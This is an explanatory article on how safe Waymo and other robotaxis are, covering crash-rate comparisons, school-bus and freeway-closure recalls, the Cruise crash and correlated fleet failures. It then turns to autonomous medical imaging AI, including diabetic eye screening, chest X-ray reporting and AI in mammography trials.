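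- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** By Waymo's account, its car had slowed to 8 mph for a right turn when a motorcycle hit its left rear corner. A second car then struck the rider. Police identified that car's driver in connection with a hit-and-run charge, which doesn't settle who caused the first impact.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** Police said that an SUV hit a man crossing outside a crosswalk and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo. Waymo said its car had slowed and touched him at about 5 mph. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reported that the Waymo wasn't to blame.

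Nobody has shown that a Waymo caused any of these deaths, though Reyes points out that the early accounts aren't final findings. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that a later collision involving two Waymos, on November 16, left one person with life-threatening injuries, which could add to the number of deaths.

A fair comparison has to count the deaths in Waymo's crashes, even if other drivers were to blame for all of them, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong.

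The IIHS data allow a rough version of that comparison. Human drivers on city streets were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. (This is more often than one death per 91 million miles partly because a fatal crash can involve several drivers.) At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo was in two by the end of June. If Waymo's true rate matched the human one, it would have had about a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. This is encouraging, but 6% is just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance, and the two sets of miles come from different years and a different mix of streets.

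More miles won't fully solve the problem, because Waymo keeps changing its software and older miles are weaker evidence about the current version. Simulation can provide evidence sooner. Waymo recreated fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they covered only situations that people had failed to handle, not new kinds of mistakes that software might make.

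### How fair is the comparison?

A car that is safer than the average human driver might still be worse than a careful one, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Waymo replies that it is measuring the change from how people drive now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites an insurance study with Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years. That helps answer the objection that the human figure includes old cars, but not the objection that it includes drunk drivers.

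Empty cars also make Waymo's injury figures look better, because there is nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and injuries were less common in those. Waymo responds that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent, and empty seats can't explain that difference.

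David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative doubts that the streets and trips are similar enough for a fair comparison. Aitken Law's *Speeding Toward the Future* quotes his view that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi is more or less likely to crash than a person making an equivalent trip. Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This could bias the comparison against Waymo, since crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% for humans. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with taxi drivers, but says suitable public data don't exist. Zipper is right that nobody has compared identical trips. But the missing factors would have to make human driving several times more dangerous to explain the whole difference in injury crashes.

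Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault in crashes, which it says is a legal question. Outside reviews mostly find other drivers at fault. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* looked at 45 major crashes and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a mechanical failure, when a front wheel came off in Austin. A car can still provoke crashes without being legally at fault, for example by braking unexpectedly. If Waymo's cars often did this, other drivers should hit them from behind more often than they hit each other. Teoh and colleagues found that the rate was 40% lower for Waymo's cars, although there were only 13 such crashes and the difference could be due to chance.

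Some critics object that Waymo's cars get help from remote staff. Waymo says this has always been part of the design, and that an outside audit found its remote assistance followed industry best practice. The crash rate measures how safe the cars and staff are together, which is what matters to passengers and pedestrians, but it doesn't show how safe the software would be alone.

Robotaxis could also add to traffic. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes, but the threshold is higher. If a Waymo mile carries 18% of the human risk of an injury crash, the company could drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced without increasing injury crashes. This assumes that its passengers would otherwise have gone by car. If they would have taken a train, nearly every crash would be an additional one.

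### What other companies publish

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* describes Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles, so the other operators' crash rates can't be calculated. Crash counts alone are misleading because they don't account for how much each company drives. By Reyes's count, Waymo was involved in 1,200 of the 1,434 automated-driving crashes reported for June 2025 to July 2026, but it also drives far more than its rivals.

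A crash count means little without the number of miles driven. Teoh and colleagues judged that ten of the crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, from 2021 to 2024 were reportable or possibly reportable. Ten crashes in 10 million miles would be a much better record than the human average, while ten in one million would be about two and a half times worse.

Tesla has published some mileage figures for its robotaxis, but not enough to establish a crash rate. The company said that its first 380,000 miles without a safety monitor had passed with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). "Notable" has no standard meaning. Even if it covered every crash that a person would report to the police, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 7.9 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate in the IIHS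 study. An average human driver would have about a one in five chance of driving 380,000 miles without a reportable crash.

Tesla has far more data on Full Self-Driving, a feature in its customers' cars that a human must supervise. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reported the company's claim and the senators' response. When a human is ready to take over, the crash rate measures the human and the software together. It also depends on where people use the feature, since highway miles are usually easier than city miles.

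*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critic's newsletter, argues that crashes with FSD are now rising faster than miles driven. Away from highways, crashes in which an airbag deployed rose 186% in a year, reaching 414 for January through September 2026. City driving has also grown as a share of FSD driving, which could raise the crash rate even if the software hadn't become worse. Neither Tesla's claim nor this criticism establishes how safe Tesla's cars are with nobody supervising.

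Chinese operators such as Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide are even harder to judge, because the US order doesn't cover their driving in China. They publicize their ride counts and fleet sizes, but calculating a crash rate also requires a full count of crashes and the miles driven. Comparing it with human driving would require the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets, where traffic may be very different from Phoenix. Without those figures, there's no basis for calling these services safer or more dangerous than human drivers, and Waymo's results can't substitute for the missing data.

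For the United States, Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators make every company report its miles by month and location, separating supervised from driverless driving. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring as the fleets expand. The researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand. Their results, published in July 2026, only run through the end of 2024, and Waymo has driven most of its miles since then.

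## Why do driverless cars still make mistakes that people rarely make?

Driverless cars make many of their strangest mistakes when something temporary overrides the normal rules of the road, such as a school bus with its lights flashing, a row of cones or a police officer directing traffic. Most people understand these signals even in situations they have never seen. The software has to recognize them and give them priority over its other goals. Since all the cars in a fleet run much the same software, they can all make the same mistake.

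### School buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta and stopped beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, described in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had probably been similar incidents.

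Austin's school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo traced the problem to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, a rule that makes sense for a city bus. After the update, a car that had detected a school bus and stopped for it would sometimes apply this rule, calculate that it was in the bus's way, and move off.

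Waymo installed a software correction between November 5 and 17 to stop its robotaxis from illegally passing school buses, and filed a recall on December 10. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reported that five incidents had occurred after Waymo said it had updated the software, and that Austin's school district had then asked the company to stop driving at bus times. Waymo refused, saying it believed its fixes were good enough, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025).

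The incidents continued. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had its signals on. A worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes this in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Correcting the August flaw couldn't have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, but a driver who has already stopped and looked at the bus is much less likely to make this mistake.

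On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened RQ26006, a *recall query*, which investigates whether an earlier recall worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the total is hidden from the public, and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

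The fix may still have reduced the number of incidents per mile, since the flawed software was in wide use for only about two months, whereas the investigation continued for almost a year after the fix. But NHTSA described the number of reports as large, and the fix was supposed to stop the behavior. The lack of citations is only weak evidence that the behavior has stopped, since police don't see every violation.

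### How a software recall works

A software recall can usually be done without taking cars to a garage. The company files a report with NHTSA describing the defect, the number of vehicles affected, the order of events and the remedy. Carmakers normally have to notify owners as well, but Waymo owns its whole fleet and can install new software itself.

In 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because their software could let them hit chains and gates. NHTSA noted that the company had already repaired all of them by December 26, 2024.

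The remedy can also be to restrict when and where the cars drive instead of improving their software. In April 2026 an empty Waymo detected deep floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and its interim remedy was to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars are allowed to drive, but didn't make them better at handling floods.

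A large recall number mostly reflects the size of the fleet. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because they all ran the same software, though only a few had illegally passed a school bus.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has tried several times to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones. The table combines Waymo's account of the spring incidents, from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), with press reports of the company's November filing.

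| 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learned of closures and responded to them |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall, updated the software in June and began returning to freeways on June 25 |
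| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents involved closed lanes | Released an update on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, California | Stopped freeway trips nationwide after California's order |

In May, Waymo's software either failed to recognize a construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In The Washington Times (2026), a passenger described speeding through a Bay Area work zone while nobody answered the call for help. Waymo's fix in June included making cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone and giving remote staff more ability to help.

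The day after the US 101 incident, another Waymo tried to get past a police traffic break, in which officers hold back all the lanes to slow traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department calling the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

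Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. The closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles, as Hale (2026) also reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that was the number in the June recall. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. On November 30, it was still working on a fix and keeping its cars off freeways.

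The other recall concerns officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something briefly blocked its view of the officer and the car was in a collision. Waymo had finished updating its cars for this problem on November 6.

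### The Cruise crash

The most serious failure of this kind involved Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. Pulling over is often sensible after a side impact because it clears the lane, but it was a terrible choice with a person under the car. Most drivers who had just hit a pedestrian and could no longer see her would get out and look.

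When Cruise staff met regulators the next day, they played a video of the crash but didn't mention the worst part, the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise recalled 950 cars in November. It later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Public crash data for other driverless cars come from the same kind of company report, so their accuracy depends on companies describing crashes honestly.

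### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars correctly treat an intersection with dark lights as a four-way stop. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote assistance to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the replies were delayed, and the waiting cars blocked intersections and worsened the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. It then said it would give its cars information about local power cuts so they could cross intersections more decisively.

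Contacting remote staff is a good policy when one car can't handle a situation, because it takes little effort and may prevent a crash. The policy failed during the blackout because hundreds of cars can need help at once, and a company with enough remote staff for an ordinary day won't have enough for them all.

### Why these scenes are hard

These mistakes persist partly because the scenes involved are rare. Waymo's cars covered about 3.9 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9 amount to about one per two million miles. A test drive of one million miles would have a 61% chance of encountering none. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, since the total includes city streets. Nobody publishes a comparable rate for human drivers, so it is plausible but unproven that people have such incidents less often.

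Temporary instructions are also hard because they contradict more permanent information. The car's map may show a lane as open when cones now block it, and an officer may wave a car through a red light. A gesture lasts only a moment, so the car has to store it. If a truck passes between a human driver and the officer, the driver assumes that the last instruction still applies. Software has to make the same assumption and detect when it no longer holds.

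Some of these cars detected the important object and still made the wrong choice, so rare scenes and unclear signals don't explain every mistake. The Waymo in Atlanta stopped for the bus, and the one on the flooded road detected the water. These failures look more like errors in setting priorities than in seeing. A car needs to avoid blocking buses, steer away from hazards and clear the lane after a crash, and each goal is reasonable unless it conflicts with a more important one. Learning from human driving works poorly here if few examples contain such a conflict.

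### Why fixes fail on the road

Engineers can replay the drives that went wrong and check that new software handles them. This is necessary, but it mostly shows that the software can handle those particular drives. The next road closure may differ in its cones, its lighting and the car's reason for changing lanes. Waymo validated its school-bus correction before installing it. Wilkins (2026) pointed out in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that three more cars drove into a freeway closure just three days after the company's November 6 freeway update.

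By June, Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon researcher, saw a pattern in Waymo's problems with floods, school buses and construction zones. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he argued that each time, the company had kept operating after a quick fix and then run into more trouble. He thought Waymo should have stood down after the first freeway incident on April 11, and asked whether its move toward end-to-end learning had made problems harder to fix.

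The freeway incidents in October and November strengthen his main criticism. His suggestion about end-to-end learning is less certain. Failures in such systems are hard to explain, which would fit his suggestion, but Waymo traced the school-bus flaw to a specific change in a specific release within about a month. Pausing service after every incident would also put people at greater risk if they then made the same trips in more dangerous human-driven cars. This is a weak defense of staying on freeways, though, because Waymo could have limited its cars to city streets, where the evidence for their safety is much better.

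### Correlated failure

In a *correlated failure*, many vehicles make the same error at once because they run the same software. Seven Waymos entered closed lanes on May 18. If each car had a very small, independent chance of doing so, seven in one day would be extremely unlikely. It's much less surprising if they all had the same flaw and encountered similar closures.

Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck during a power cut. On average, one gets stuck, and it's very unlikely that more than a handful do. Now suppose 1,000 driverless cars run identical software that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that a power cut would trigger. The average is still one stuck car, but either none get stuck or all 1,000 do, which is too many for a city to tow easily.

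Real fleets are less extreme because their cars encounter different situations. Many people can also make the same mistake, as they did around the school bus in Austin. But cars that share software can all receive a new flaw in the same month, which doesn't happen to human drivers. If many carmakers bought their driving software from one supplier, a single flaw could affect competing brands.

Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars for the school-bus flaw in 12 days. Teaching 3,000 people to drive differently around buses would take far longer and work less reliably.

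The same process can spread new flaws, so companies release software to part of the fleet first. This catches common problems but can miss rare ones. The release that caused the school-bus flaw came out on August 20 and didn't reach most of the fleet until mid-September. Waymo knows of no incident before September 22, so nearly a month of limited use hadn't revealed the flaw.

### What the averages miss

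Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with these failures because most of them injured nobody and some involved no contact. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything adds miles to the safety record but no crashes.

Freeway injuries might barely change Waymo's overall safety record. Its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. If it had included them, and each of the 13 freeway incidents in April and May had injured one person, Waymo's total through June would have risen from about 183 injury crashes to 196, still 81% below the 1,024 expected from human drivers. Yet several of the injured could have been road workers hit at freeway speed. A fleet can make the public safer overall while making a particular job more dangerous for people who may never ride in a robotaxi.

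The lack of collisions so far is only modestly reassuring. Even if the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn were independent, having no collisions would be consistent with a collision risk as high as 24% per incident. The true risk is probably lower, since a car that ignores cones may still brake for a person. But construction workers often stand behind equipment, and a car needs far more room to stop at 65 mph than at city speeds.

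Crash rates also leave out delays to emergency crews. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of robotaxis interfering with its work, such as by stopping in front of fire trucks or driving into emergency scenes. If a stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance and the patient died, the crash rate wouldn't include that death.

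## Which medical AI already gives a result without a doctor?

The most independent medical AI systems are narrow ones that sort images into normal and abnormal. In the United States, software screens people with diabetes for eye disease and gives them a result that no doctor has reviewed. European rules allow software to report some normal chest X-rays without a doctor and, since September 2026, some normal mammograms. Nearly all other imaging AI works alongside a radiologist.

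### How software turns a scan into a yes or no

A computer stores a scan as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each point. Many image classifiers are *convolutional neural networks*, which slide small filters across this grid. The first filters respond to simple patterns such as edges and dots. Later ones combine these into larger patterns, such as a bulging blood vessel, and the last layer produces a single score, for example between 0 and 1. Developers train the network on images with known diagnoses, adjusting the filters until images that show disease tend to score higher than those that don't.

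The developer also has to choose a threshold, and the software flags every image that scores above it. Suppose an eye with early disease scores 0.3 and a healthy eye with an odd reflection scores 0.4. A threshold of 0.25 catches the disease but also flags the healthy eye, and any threshold high enough to clear the healthy eye misses the disease.

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Changing the test's threshold raises one but lowers the other, so improving both takes a better classifier. An early AI system for diabetic eye disease had a sensitivity of 96.8% but a specificity of only 59.4%, according to *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging*. It would have raised 365 false alarms among 900 healthy people. Its developers then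 switched to deep learning, which raised specificity to 87% without reducing sensitivity and would cut the false alarms to 117.

The best threshold depends on what happens after the software gives its result. A false alarm may take up a patient's afternoon if it only leads to a visit to an eye doctor, but a miss could delay a cancer diagnosis by months if the software clears a chest X-ray that nobody will look at again.

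### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, and treatment works best when doctors find the damage early. But fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye exams as often as they should. With IDx-DR, they can have the test at clinics they already visit. A staff member photographs both retinas. The software checks that the pictures are good enough, then reports within seconds whether it has detected more than mild disease. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist.

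In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, authorized IDx-DR for adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinal disease. IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorized in any field of medicine.

The evidence came from a trial of 900 people at ten primary care sites, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The staff who photographed the participants' eyes had no experience of doing so and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and experienced readers graded those images without knowing the AI's answer. IDx, the maker, funded the trial, but an outside company locked the software before the trial and denied IDx access to the results.

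IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If 1,000 people took the test and 10% of them had the disease, the results would look like this:

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people with the disease | 87 | 13 |
| 900 people without it | 84 | 816 |

(Rounding the specificity to 91% would give 81 false alarms.) Only about half of the 171 people flagged would have the disease. A negative result is more reliable, because about 1 in 64 of the people cleared (13 of 829) would have it.

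Most of the people the software missed had milder disease. It flagged 37 of the 38 participants whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. When the researchers also counted swelling visible only on a more detailed scan, it flagged 47 of 51. Someone with a milder case may be caught at the next annual test if they come back for it.

Abràmoff and colleagues note that in earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. Those studies involved different patients, so they don't prove that the software beats specialists. In the trial, the software couldn't give a result for 33 people (4%) because their pictures were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. Another 40 participants lacked a complete expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

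IDx-DR also looks for only one disease. It didn't flag six people with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. The researchers estimated that about two of them had glaucoma, which a doctor examining the whole eye might have noticed.

Use of autonomous eye screening has grown slowly. US clinics have had a billing code for it since 2021, but fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. The maker of IDx-DR reports that over 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Competitors have followed, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients.

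The biggest benefit may come from testing people who would otherwise skip the exam. In clinics for young people with diabetes, autonomous AI raised the screening rate from 49% to 95%, according to the *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*. If 100 patients have the disease, a perfect specialist who sees 49 of them finds 49 cases, while software with 87% sensitivity that tests 95 of them finds about 83. The software's advantage shrinks if the people it flags don't see a specialist for treatment.

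### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, looks for 75 kinds of abnormality on a chest X-ray. If it finds none, it writes the report itself. Otherwise, it sends the image to a radiologist. In March 2022, it received a CE mark, which allows a device to be sold in Europe. *AI Enters the Radiology Department* describes the mark as covering the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. There doesn't seem to be a public count of the hospitals that let it report alone in 2026.

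In the UK, a human operator must sign off every report, which rules out autonomous reporting, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). In the US, the FDA gave "breakthrough" status in June 2026 to Aidoc's First Read, which writes preliminary drafts of chest X-ray reports rather than autonomous reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Breakthrough status is not an FDA authorization.

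Developers of these systems set the threshold to avoid missing disease. Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivities above 99% but specificities of 28% to 67%. Low specificity is less of a problem here than in eye screening, because a radiologist reads the X-ray as usual after a false alarm, but it limits how much work the software saves.

In a UK study of ChestLink, clinicians had judged 37,048 of 82,761 chest X-rays (45%) normal, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. With that mix, software with a specificity of 28% to 67% would correctly clear between 125 and 300 of every 1,000 X-rays, taking them off radiologists' lists. At 99% sensitivity, it would also wrongly clear 5 or 6 of the 552 abnormal ones.

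Whether those misses matter depends on what counts as abnormal. An old scar may be harmless, but a small tumor is not, and Nash and colleagues point out that studies define "normal" differently. Even a correct "normal" result can mislead, because software that analyzes only the image can't account for the patient's history or symptoms. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, for example, may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows.

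### What the AI did in Sweden's mammography trial

The strongest trial evidence for AI in breast screening comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. European screening programs normally have two radiologists read each one. MASAI tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed only one reader.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the 7.2% of mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images, and radiologists were told to look at the marks only after reading the image themselves.

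The first three rows below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last two come from the trial's final results, published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues), and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

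| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who didn't have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. They did 44% fewer readings because most second readings were dropped.

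*Interval cancers* are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. They matter because they include the cancers that screening missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading wasn't substantially worse on this measure, and it did.

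The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that were found at screening, which was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner could help. But some might never have caused harm, and finding those raises the measured sensitivity just as much. The AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring. But the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

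The results also depended heavily on the radiologists. The software gave 3,800 women the top score of 10, but radiologists recalled only 1,110 women in the whole AI group, including some with lower scores. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have more than tripled that number.

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received the first CE mark for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that the main study behind it, covering 463,094 women in Germany, tested AI-supported double reading rather than AI reading alone. Radiologists in that study also chose when to use the AI, so the groups weren't randomized. Screening programs don't have to adopt the new mode, and Vara doesn't expect them to right away. MASAI doesn't provide the missing evidence either,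 because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in that trial.

### Why accuracy can drop at a new hospital

Sensitivity and specificity aren't fixed properties of the software. They also depend on the patients, the equipment and the way staff work.

How common and how advanced a disease is varies from one hospital's patients to another's. If 24% of the people tested have diabetic eye disease, as in the IDx-DR trial, about three-quarters of those flagged have it. If 10% have it, the share falls to about half, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity can also fall if the new hospital sees more early disease, which is harder to detect.

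A new scanner might produce slightly softer images that lower every score by 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, a tumor that used to score 0.53 would now score 0.48, and the software would report the scan as clear. Local practices can also cause errors. If one hospital uses portable X-ray machines mainly for its sickest patients, the software may learn to associate the look of those images with disease. It would then be less accurate at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

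IDx-DR's sensitivity fell from 97% in the laboratory to 87% in the clinic, although the software was almost identical. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that part of the drop came from less experienced photographers and a less selective group of patients. Part of it probably came from a stricter test, because the trial's expert graders had better images than the software did. Lower sensitivity at a new site therefore doesn't always mean the software is performing worse.

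An older warning came from a model that used hospital records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of record-keeping software, had already sold it to hospitals when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported considerably higher figures. Sánchez notes that routine use hadn't revealed the problem.

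The MASAI trial in Sweden is a milder and more recent example. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to give about 10% of mammograms the top score, but only 7.2% got it in the trial. That didn't make the trial's results worse, but the score determined how many women got a second reader, so a similar shift elsewhere could change who gets one.

A software update can change a model's scores even at the same hospital. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of a mammography model. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. The newer version did better, but a hospital that chose its threshold using the older one would need to recheck that threshold.

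Before a clinic starts using ChestLink, Oxipit runs the clinic's own X-rays through it. This can reveal a poor match with the local scanners, but not later changes. Vara monitors each site and returns it to full radiologist reading if measures such as the cancer detection rate move outside set limits. Some signals arrive slowly, though, because an interval cancer may take up to two years to appear.

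Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has cleared. This works, but it takes a lot of reading when misses are rare. By the rule of three, radiologists would have to check about 3,000 cleared images and find no misses to be 95% confident that the software misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. A small hospital could take a long time to read that many, and a new scanner or software update would restart the count.

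## Does general-purpose AI diagnose better than doctors?

General-purpose AI models now beat generalist doctors at diagnosing simulated patients, often by a wide margin. There is much less evidence from real patients. When a Google system interviewed 100 people before their appointments at a Boston clinic, reviewers rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors'. No trial seems to have shown yet that patients end up healthier when an AI diagnoses them.

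Unlike screening software, these models can ask a patient questions and suggest anything from a pulled muscle to a rare cancer.

### Diagnosing one step at a time

For years, researchers mostly tested models on written cases that contained all the relevant facts, often with a list of answers to choose from. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024) pointed out that this is very different from a doctor's daily work, which involves gathering the facts first. If a written case mentions that a patient with a shadow on the lung recently explored a cave, the model skips what may be the hardest step, which is thinking to ask about it.

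In *sequential diagnosis*, a doctor or AI asks questions and orders tests one step at a time. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes SDBench, a test of this skill built by Microsoft. The test uses 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks these cases for teaching, so most are very difficult.

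Each case starts with two or three sentences. In one, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, and antibiotics haven't helped. The participant, human or machine, can then ask questions or order tests, but gets only one attempt at a diagnosis.

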